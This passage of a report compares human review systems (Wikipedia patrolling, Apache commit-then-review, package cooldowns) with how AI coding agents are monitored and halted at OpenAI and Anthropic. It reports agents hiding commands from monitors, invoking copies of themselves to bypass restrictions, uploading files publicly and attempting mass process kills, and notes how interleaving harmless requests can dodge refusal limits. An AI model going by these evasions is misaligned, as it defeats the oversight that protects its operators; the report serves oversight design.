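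Many editors also have a stake in what they watch. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimate that the most active 0.1% of editors, about 4,200 people, contributed 44% of Wikipedia's content, weighted by how often people viewed it. They didn't study why people patrol, but people who wrote so much of what readers see have an obvious reason to protect it, just as a team has reason to protect a server that an agent proposes to delete.

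Even so, checking each edit once for 30 seconds would take more than 2,300 hours a day at the 2007 study's rate of 280,000 edits a day. Priedhorsky and colleagues suggested dividing this work among 28,000 people, each working five minutes a day. The short shifts might reduce fatigue, but they wouldn't give anyone time to investigate a well-made hoax.

### Review before publication

Some editions of Wikipedia require prior approval for edits by people who aren't yet trusted. Under a system called flagged revisions, readers see the last approved version of a page until an experienced volunteer approves an edit by a newcomer or someone without an account. German Wikipedia is the best-known example. English Wikipedia has a similar system, pending changes, but uses it on a much smaller scale.

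Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared 17 language editions in the year before and the year after they adopted flagged revisions. Because the editions differ so much in size, they report the results in standard deviations of each edition's own monthly figures.

| Immediate change in | Editors without accounts | First-time registered editors | All editors |
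|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Number of edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

All the changes in the first row are statistically significant, and so is the fall in edits by people without accounts. The other changes could be due to chance. The large fall in visible bad edits follows almost automatically from the design, since the queue hides an edit until somebody approves it. More surprisingly, knowing that a reviewer would look first didn't lead people to submit better edits.

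The effect on whether newcomers returned was small. Before the change, about 67% of one group of registered newcomers came back to edit again, and Tran and colleagues estimate from their model that this fell by 2%. They conclude that fears about prior approval may be overstated. But they compared each edition only with its own past, and for most outcomes their tests could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.4 standard deviations.

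Other research is less encouraging. *Accept, decline, postpone*, a 2014 paper by Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker listed in Halfaker's CV (2020), reports in its title that pre-publication review reduced newcomers' productivity on English Wikipedia. Review after publication can also discourage newcomers. Halfaker et al. identify strict quality control and automated rejection tools as key causes of the fall in the number of newcomers who stay. An AI agent won't give up after an unfair objection, so a company can object more freely than Wikipedia can, although each false objection still takes time.

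The burden on reviewers varies widely between Wikipedias. German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with the right to review, and edits by people without accounts waited a median of two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median wait was more than 13 days. When edits need approval before they appear, a backlog like this keeps good edits from readers. If edits appeared at once and the same reviewers checked them afterwards, bad edits would stay up instead. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, stopped new installations of flagged revisions in 2017 because of technical problems and the amount of support the feature needed.

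Exempting trusted editors from review keeps the queue manageable. German Wikipedia grants the exemption automatically after at least 300 edits and 30 edit comments. This threshold works because it takes a person some time and effort to reach. The hypothetical company's agents, with 10,000 actions spread evenly over a day, would reach 300 in about 43 minutes. An agent could also behave well only until the checks stop. A safer exemption would count only properly checked actions, apply only to the same kind of action, and end when the company installs a new version of the model.

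### AI-written articles and AI agents

AI-written text is hard for patrollers to catch because it can have the features that helped hoaxes survive, such as length, good formatting and plausible references. Checking whether a source supports a sentence takes much longer than spotting an obscenity. Volunteers have formed WikiProject AI Cleanup to deal with AI-written text. One member, Ellia Lebleu, discussed unreliable citations and changing detection methods in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

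English Wikipedia banned editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article text on 20 March 2026, with narrow exceptions for translation and for copyediting their own writing, according to Particle News. Newer models invent fewer facts, but Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales still considers the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

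Under the ban, a volunteer can justify removing a long article by showing that a model wrote it, whereas before they might have had to check it sentence by sentence. The ban saves work when the signs of model writing are obvious, but those signs change as models improve, and a mistaken accusation can drive away an honest newcomer.

Wikipedia requires bots to get approval in advance, whereas people can simply start editing (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017). In early 2026 volunteers noticed that an account called TomWikiAssist was an unapproved AI agent and blocked it indefinitely. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, called the ban an "overreaction", according to Gizmodo. One editor had tried to stop the agent with text meant to make the underlying model, Claude, refuse to continue, but this failed. A block works whether or not the agent follows instructions, so it is a much better way to stop one than an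 instruction to the model.

OpenAI's agents also edited without approval. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) describes an investigation that found "potentially malicious edits" meant to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from other sites. Most of the edits were tests on sandbox pages that ordinary readers don't see, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The foundation began its investigation after other organisations reported similar activity on their own sites.

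Wikis with less activity fared worse. DseWiki, a German site for software developers, was about 25 years old and little used when agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits there between May and July 2026, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*. Fortune (2026) reports that over the same months agents made close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. Wikis generally make edits easy to undo, but this gives little protection when no regular volunteers are watching. The same is true for a company that makes its agents' actions reversible but assigns nobody to watch them.

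### What a revert can't undo

Even serious damage to a wiki can often be repaired. On 5 March 2026, Wikimedia Foundation staff accidentally activated malicious code during a security review. It ran for 23 minutes and deleted pages on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers coordinate their work. The foundation made its projects read-only to stop the code from spreading and later restored the pages, according to a statement quoted in *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026).

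Reverting an edit or deleting an article doesn't undo its effects outside the wiki. Before editors exposed a hoax about an Aboriginal god called "Jar'Edo Wens", at least one nonfiction book had listed him as real, and deleting the article didn't correct the book. The OpenAI agents also sent millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's servers. The foundation suspects that these requests contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May, and reverting edits can't restore the time users lost.

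Many of the agents' actions that worry companies most, such as payments and emails, can do all their harm at once. Wikipedia can tolerate slow repairs because one person's view of a vandalised article usually does little harm. If the first view did all the harm, most of the repairs in the 2007 study, though quick, would have come too late, since 58% of the incidents lasted for more than one view.

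## The record of software review after the fact

Since the 1990s, open-source software projects have reviewed changes after accepting them. Their record is the closest match to the coding agents in the example, and it shows how quickly experts object when they do.

### Lazy consensus at Apache

*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) describes two main policies. Under review-then-commit, a form of prior approval, an author emails a proposed change to the project's mailing list and adds it to the shared code only after someone has reviewed it. Under commit-then-review, a form of execute-first, a trusted developer adds the change first, and an automatic email shows everyone what changed. Any core developer can veto a change, and a vetoed change that is already in the shared code is removed.

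The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, also has a rule that works like held execution. Under lazy consensus, which the foundation sums up as "silence gives assent", a developer announces a plan by public email, waits for objections, usually for 72 hours, and goes ahead if there are none. A veto without a justification has no weight.

Apache OpenOffice, the foundation's office software project, says a 72-hour window allows for time zones and volunteers' other commitments, and advises a longer wait if the window touches a weekend. Reading a small change takes only minutes, so most of the window gives people time to notice the proposal.

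According to the Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus*, a project's management committee votes on decisions that are binding and hard to reverse, such as publishing a release, instead of relying on lazy consensus, in which silence counts as approval. The foundation's general rules also bar lazy consensus for code changes in projects that have adopted review-then-commit. Rigby and colleagues found looser practice in the project that makes Apache's web server, which used a "lazy" form of review-then-commit.

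### How often reviewers objected

Rigby and colleagues examined the policies of 25 successful projects, at least nine of which allowed commit-then-review. They then counted the replies that changes received on the mailing lists of six projects. For four of these, they give figures for replies both before and after commit.

| Project | Proposed changes that drew a reply before commit | Commits | Commits that drew a reply afterwards |
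|---|---|---|---|
| Apache web server, 1996–2005 | 74% of 4,600 | 32,000 | 8% |
| Subversion, 2003–2008 | 97% of 2,900 | 28,000 | 8% |
| FreeBSD, 1995–2006 | 34% of 73,000 | 385,000 | 6% |
| KDE, 2002–2008 | 36% of 22,000 | 565,000 | 3% |

On the web server project, about 3,400 changes received a reply before commit and 2,600 received one afterwards. If each change reviewed in advance became one commit, about nine in ten commits had no recorded review beforehand, and four in five never received a comment.

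Developers on these projects comment only when they have something to add, so a reply usually means somebody has found a possible problem. Silence doesn't show whether anybody read the change, but Rigby and colleagues offer indirect evidence that people did. Months with more commits also had more reviews after commit, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 on the three projects other than KDE. They conclude that reviewers probably kept up. But a strong correlation doesn't show that reviews rose in proportion to commits, so the share of commits reviewed may still have fallen in busy months.

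When reviewers did object, they were quick. The ranges below cover the medians and other figures for the different projects.

| | Half of first replies within | Three-quarters within | After more than a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before commit | 2.3 to 6.5 hours | 12 to 25 hours | 2% to 5% |
| After commit | 1.9 to 4.0 hours | 9.4 to 12.8 hours | 2% to 3% |

At these speeds, a four-hour challenge window would miss about half of the objections on the slowest project. Apache's 72-hour window would catch well over three-quarters. These shares include only problems that somebody raised in reply to the commit email. They exclude, for example, a bug that surfaced in a crash report a year later, so more problems are discovered late than these figures show.

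The projects didn't record how many defects reviewers found, so Rigby and colleagues counted how often a reviewer's comments interrupted the quoted code, and called each interruption an issue. Some issues were only questions or misunderstandings. Reviewers raised one issue in the typical review after commit, compared with one or two before commit. After allowing for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and people's experience, reviewers on all four projects still raised fewer issues after commit, about 26% fewer on the web server project. Reviewers may be less demanding once code is committed, or trusted developers may choose to commit first only when a change is uncontroversial. The study can't show which policy lets through more bugs.

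### Why it worked there

The authors had earned the right to commit before review. Among changes that drew a reply after commit, the typical author had been on the project's mailing list for 1.5 to 3.5 years, depending on the project, and the most experienced reviewer had usually been there longer. The changes were also small, with a median of 12 to 35 lines, so an expert could understand one in a few minutes.

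Open-source projects send every change to a large audience, and developers choose to review those that touch their own area, where they have a stake in the code. *Understanding Broadcast Based Peer Review in Open Source Software Projects* (Rigby and Storey, 2011) contrasts this with industry, where a manager or a tool typically assigns each review to particular people. Despite the large audience, a few people did much of the reviewing. The busiest reviewers on the web server project took part in 72% of its reviews after commit, so losing one or two of them could have cut coverage sharply without any change in policy.

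Finally, reverting a change took little effort. The policy of LLVM, a large family of compiler tools, has long relied on this. Developers may merge a small change, or a change to a component they own, before review if they expect others to agree with it. They must still answer later comments, and the project encourages people to revert a faulty change promptly and discuss it afterwards.

A company can copy some of these conditions for its agents by requiring small changes, sending each one to the team that owns the code, and keeping reverts easy. But it can't copy the slow pace of commits. The web server's developers together made about nine commits a day, which a few interested people could read quickly. The agents in the example take 10,000 actions a day, and even if only one in a hundred were a commit, that would be 100 commits a day. Rigby and colleagues also chose successful, mature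 projects, so their results don't show what happens where few people care about the code.

### Waiting before installing a new version

Most software depends on packages, which are code that other people publish for reuse. If an attacker steals a maintainer's password and publishes a malicious version of a popular package, automatic updates can carry it into thousands of projects within hours. A dependency cooldown is a rule that a project won't install a new version until it has been public for some days. This is held execution on the user's side, because the project installs the version after the wait unless somebody has reported a problem.

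The idea spread after the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. Eight were discovered less than a week after they began, and a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one of the ten. Woodruff's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025) therefore recommends waiting a week.

Other measurements, covering attacks before and after Woodruff's post, also give short times. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* reports that researchers discovered malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, about three hours after their release in March 2026. The malicious packages in the August 2025 attack called s1ngularity were available for about four hours. A 12-hour wait would have blocked both attacks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found that a one-day wait would have been enough for every recent attack on its list. A personal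 blog post, *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, covers 21 incidents and gives about a day for s1ngularity and three days for a March 2025 attack on a tool called tj-actions. The two figures for s1ngularity differ by a factor of six, probably because the sources measured between different events. All these tallies, like the data on Wikipedia hoaxes, include only cases that somebody found.

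Cooldowns are now common. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that in April 2026 only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, had turned on its cooldown. The most common setting was seven days. In July, GitHub made a three-day wait the default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that, over the previous sixteen weeks, more package tools had added cooldowns than any other feature.

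A wait also delays security fixes, so GitHub exempts them. An attacker might exploit the exemption by labeling a malicious version as a security fix. Readers of *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) disagreed about how serious this risk is. One pointed out that anybody can file a public report of a security flaw. Another replied that such a report draws attention, which an attacker wants to avoid.

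Some cooldowns are configured but never take effect. Tanaka and colleagues found a project whose settings file said "default: 4" where Dependabot requires "default-days: 4". Dependabot ignored the line, so the project had no cooldown. Nesbitt reports that an old version of the tool pnpm also ignored the cooldown setting, and that the newest versions of pnpm and npm stop with an error when they encounter an unrecognised setting. A company that relies on a challenge window should test it by submitting a harmless action and checking that it is delayed.

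### Who looks during the wait

A cooldown protects a project only if somebody finds the problem before the wait ends. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that people who wait are using everyone else as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". Paterson argues that if all users waited a week, the attack would start a week later.

Woodruff replies that the main detectors are security companies, not users. These companies scan new packages without waiting for a victim, because finding malware first earns them money and reputation. Woodruff adds that some people will always install new versions immediately. AWS supports the first point, reporting that scanners can start only when a package becomes public. A cooldown then gives the scanners time to finish before the package runs on anyone's machine.

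This reply is persuasive for crude attacks, such as a package that starts sending passwords to a strange server. It is weaker for attacks that a scanner doesn't recognise, because those are discovered only when somebody runs the code and notices something odd. The tallies aren't enough to test the reply, because they give the time to discovery but not who made each discovery or whether that person had installed the package.

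Paterson's alternative is an upload queue, in which the package index itself holds each new version for a few days before distributing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine it in the meantime, and the index would notify the maintainers, so one whose password had been stolen would learn of a release they hadn't made. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks developers have grown too used to instant publication to give it up. One reason, given by one of Brockmeier's readers, is that a developer who changes a chain of three or four packages, each relying on the last, might have to wait for each in turn.

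Likewise, a person or a model must be assigned to look at an agent's actions while they are held. Cooldowns are also directly useful for agents that install packages. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes their aim as bringing response times to automated attacks "back into the realm of human intervention".

### The xz backdoor

The exception in Woodruff's tally was xz, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2024 an attacker released versions containing a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's servers. The versions stayed public for about five weeks, so a project with a seven-day or even a 14-day cooldown would still have installed the backdoor.

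Tanaka and colleagues recount how the attacker planted the backdoor after a long campaign to win the trust of the project's maintainer. The attacker did useful work, became a maintainer too, and could then publish releases in the normal way without stealing a password. Commit-then-review relies on trusted authors, and the attacker had set out to become one. The attacker hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data, where few reviewers would look and scanners found nothing.

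Andres Freund, a database developer from outside the project, found the backdoor after noticing that logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. This fits Paterson's objection far better than Woodruff's reply, because Freund was running the new version. If everyone had waited five weeks to install it, the backdoor might have gone undetected much longer.

A very long wait did keep the backdoor out of Debian's stable release, which consists of older versions that have already been through months of testing. But the wait also leaves users with old bugs. A commenter in a forum thread on Woodruff's post, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, complains of reporting a bug only to learn that the developers had fixed it nine months earlier.

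An AI agent working against its company could earn a lighter review in the same way, with 1,000 harmless small changes.

### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

AI tools have increased the amount of code that reviewers face. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of them showed signs of AI use. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI and can't say how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

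The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Humans approved about half of the pull requests without comment, both before and after. The company officially reviewed code before merging it, but by the end nearly a third of pull requests had no human review, so a person could object to those only if they happened to look at them.

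The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, since a sudden collapse in quality would probably have caused more reverts. But people revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious fault and people notice half of them. They revert 1% of changes, and another 1% have a fault nobody noticed. If faults then rise to 4% and people notice only a quarter, they still revert 1%, but the share with an unnoticed fault rises to 3%.

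Counts of reverts also miss outages, code that works but is hard to maintain, and faults that developers fix with a new change. He and colleagues looked for such follow-up fixes and found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. But the researchers also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times as AI use rose, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's bug reports, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

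Human attention to code has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones than for others. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for changes without detectable AI help. The second drop suggests that the surge in new code takes reviewers' attention away from everything else.

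Open-source projects may even have shifted scrutiny to the wrong contributors. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. At Apache, by contrast, developers needed long experience before they could skip prior review.

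### OpenAI's automated code reviewer

Automated reviewers can restore coverage, but their makers have to decide how likely a problem must be before the reviewer reports it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that checks every pull request at OpenAI. They accepted missing some bugs to get fewer false alarms, because developers ignore or switch off a tool that raises too many.

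They weigh the value of each comment. Let g be the chance that it is correct, S the cost it saves if so, V the cost of having a person check it, and F the damage from a false alarm. The expected value is

gS − V − (1 − g)F.

A comment is therefore worth making when g is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose V and F are $10 each. The reviewer should comment on a bug that would cost $190 if it is at least 10% sure, and on a fault that would cost $1 million if there is even a 1 in 50,000 chance that the fault is real. A single strict threshold suits ordinary bugs but would be much too high for a change that could wipe a database. A company could set a lower threshold for dangerous parts of its code, and OpenAI's reviewer accepts such instructions for each project.

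The reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. In use, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

That figure measures how often a comment was useful enough to act on, not how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues did test the reviewer on known bugs, but only on ones that an earlier model had pointed out and people had then confirmed, so the test couldn't include bugs that both the model and the people had overlooked.

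The results were slightly worse for AI-written code. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing time, its catch rate fell faster on AI-written code. Shared blind spots are one possible cause, since the reviewer and the coding agent were the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues still judged the reviewer about equally effective on both kinds of code, and they saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix.

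Their main worry is that teams will treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. Silence from this reviewer does mean more than silence on Apache's mailing list, because the log proves that it examined the change. But its makers trained it to keep quiet when it is unsure, so the team may be unable to tell a change it had doubts about from one it found harmless.

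## How deployed AI agents are reviewed

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both require approval for some actions and let the rest run without review. Neither gives the user a set time to object. OpenAI's monitoring of the agents its own staff use comes closer to accept-unless-challenged review, because the actions run first and a monitor can flag them afterwards.

| Actions | Who checks them | When they run | Closest rule |
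|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, inside the sandbox | Nobody | At once | No review |
| Codex, requests to leave the sandbox | An AI reviewer | After it approves | Prior approval |
| Claude Code in auto mode, edits inside the project | The user, if they look | At once | After-the-fact audit |
| Claude Code in auto mode, shell commands and web requests | An AI classifier | After it allows them | Prior approval |
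| OpenAI's internal coding agents | An AI monitor, then a person in serious cases | At once | Execute-first, with no deadline or promised reversal |

### Codex's Auto-review

In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the AI reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person had to answer 3 questions instead of 720.

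Codex's review counts as prior approval only if an action is blocked when the reviewer doesn't answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, Codex treats a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. That message would be pointless if the action had gone ahead, so a timeout presumably blocks it. Inside the sandbox, nobody receives a review request, and a user who wants to undo an edit has to find it first.

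When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result another way. The agent must either find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. The user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer judges the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't leave the decision to the user.

Codex also ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Suppose each harmful request has an independent 10% chance of approval. An agent that makes three harmful requests in a row has a 27% chance of getting at least one approved. If it makes harmless requests in between, which reset the count of consecutive refusals, it can make ten harmful requests and has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. The real chances are probably lower because repeated attempts usually resemble each other. A string of refusals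 is still a good reason for a person to look at the whole run.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

Anthropic divides the agent's tool calls into three groups. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so those calls run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because the user can review them through version control. The classifier checks most other actions before they run, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

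In auto mode, edits inside the project come closest to execute-first, but nothing prompts the user to review them by a particular time, and the agent keeps building on them.

Auto mode includes one check after the fact. When an agent delegates part of a job to a second agent, the classifier reviews all of the second agent's actions before the results come back. If it finds a problem, the first agent receives a warning along with the results. The warning doesn't reverse anything the second agent has already done.

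Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running without a user to ask, it ends the process.

Some actions that auto mode has blocked inside Anthropic show why checking an action before it runs is worth the wait. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Someone who objected five minutes later could have had the training jobs restarted, at some cost, but couldn't have made the report secret again.

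Some of Anthropic's customers divide review in a similar way. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, describes switching out of auto mode in sessions that touch production systems and verifying each tool call by hand. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, ran an agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and it produced three pull requests. An AI approved the agent's actions overnight, but Zhou's team can still reject the finished code. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their accounts show how some careful users divide the work but not how common the practice is.

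### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that an AI monitor was reading 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, under 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups that the company was working to cover.

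Unlike execute-first review, this arrangement has no deadline after which an action becomes final, and an objection doesn't automatically reverse the action. The 30 minutes cover only the time until a serious case reaches a person, who then needs more time to judge it and repair the damage.

The monitor caught agents encoding commands to hide them from monitors and calling other versions of themselves to get around restrictions. Others tried to upload files to the public internet. In one case, after hundreds of automated prompts asking for the time, an agent began answering with instructions to delete the folder that holds the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. It had found no sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

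Critics asked how OpenAI could trust a model to report on itself. A researcher who works on the system agreed that OpenAI needed to measure collusion, but thought the most powerful models were still the best main monitors because the problem was usually an agent's excessive focus on completing its task. OpenAI also runs several monitors on each record, including older models. That should help, although the studies of shared errors suggest that a second model often misses what the first missed.

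Another critic questioned the evidence that the monitor works. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported on their own, plus further cases, but employees report only what they notice, so this test can't reveal an attack that both they and the monitor missed. The researcher replied that an agent would have to plan such an attack, and that current models seem unable to hide their planning from a monitor that reads their reasoning. The reply is reasonable for models that think in writing, but it doesn't apply to a model that can plan without writing its thoughts down. The researcher added that attacking the monitor to find its weaknesses was now a high priority.

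The coverage figure also applied only to internal coding traffic. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other model use involving tools. The company now requires monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as one it calls Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

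The newer system begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces. These pass possible problems to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it covers. OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). If an agent's average action costs ten cents to compute, monitoring at that rate adds two cents, less than the five cents that the screen costs in the worked example.

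### How fast OpenAI can stop a job

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, separate from the monitor, that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works: the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay comes from a cache that briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

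Stopping an agent is now a small part of the total delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a problem, and for the most serious alerts it allows the on-call teams another 30 minutes. The halt itself adds 35 seconds. An agent that takes one step a minute could take about 60 more steps in that time, almost all of them before the halt begins. To reduce the damage much further, OpenAI would have to detect or judge problems faster, or let the monitor pause a job before a person has looked. According to 凤凰网, the monitor can already do this when the risk is high enough.

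If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. A company that accepts its agents' actions by default could do the same, so that an agent that disabled the objection channel would block its own actions. If the company relied on an ordinary cancel button instead, an agent that disabled the button would remove the only obstacle to its actions.

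The halt blocks further output from the model but may not stop everything the model has started. A script that an agent launched to delete files one by one, for example, may keep running unless another control ends it. Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, not the agents that customers run.

### What users approve

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The approval rate for prompts was 93% in an earlier count.

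A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic's trial with paid testers is better evidence of inattention. The rejected plans don't prove careful safety review either, because a user can reject a harmless plan when another approach would work better.

Even so, a plan is probably better to show a challenger than a single command. The user sees it while thinking about the task, it describes the intended result, and there is only one to read instead of dozens of prompts. A company could hold each plan for ten minutes and let the agent proceed if nobody objects. The company would still need to check that the agent follows the plan.

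Many users have already stopped approving each action in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Some 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In the cost model, these users are in the "no review" row. A challenge window with a reliable AI reviewer would give them more oversight than they have now, although it would look like a loss if compared with careful approval.

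### Comparing harm in the two modes

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, would score 7 out of 10 for severity.

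Harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. But the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the reviewers may not have caused the gap.

The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions are flagged. Suppose 63 in every 100,000 sessions contain serious unintended harm in both modes. If the safety system flags those 63 and 937 harmless ones under manual approval, 6.3% of flagged sessions are harmful. If it flags 63 harmful sessions and 2,562 harmless ones in auto mode, the rate falls to 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented no additional harm. This could happen if the system flags sessions in which the classifier has just blocked a dangerous command. If the system instead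 flags fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's real advantage is larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic doesn't report the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

Users also choose the mode to suit the task. People like Kunsman go back to manual checks for work on production systems, where a mistake does more damage. If 15% of flagged production sessions and 1% of other flagged sessions contained serious harm in either mode, production work would have to make up 38% of flagged manual sessions and 10% of flagged auto mode sessions to produce Anthropic's figures. That difference is large but not implausible.

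Session length may bias the comparison the other way, against auto mode. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, and a comparison per session understates auto mode's advantage. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by assigning the mode at random and counting harm per action across all sessions. That experiment would still compare a human approver with an AI approver, so it wouldn't show whether either would object in time to an action that runs by default.

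### How practitioners say they review agents

*Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, helps explain why approval becomes a habit. The researchers interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Many of the questions allowed more than one answer.

| Practice | Share of 107 respondents |
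|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent as it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |

These are self-reports, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The volunteers came from the researchers' contacts and online communities, so they may also hold stronger views about permissions than most users. The true share of inattentive users is therefore probably at least as high as the share who admit to it.

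Designers can learn more from what people look for when they review requests. About 77% check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Some 56% would never grant full administrator access, but only 23% would never allow a deletion. Interviewees cared about whether they could undo an action and whether it fitted the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt show whether and how the user can reverse the action. A notice that opens a challenge window needs the same information so that the challenger can judge how much harm a late objection could still prevent.

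Time pressure can lead people to skip review altogether. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some code described generating it, testing it and shipping it without reading any of it. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster.

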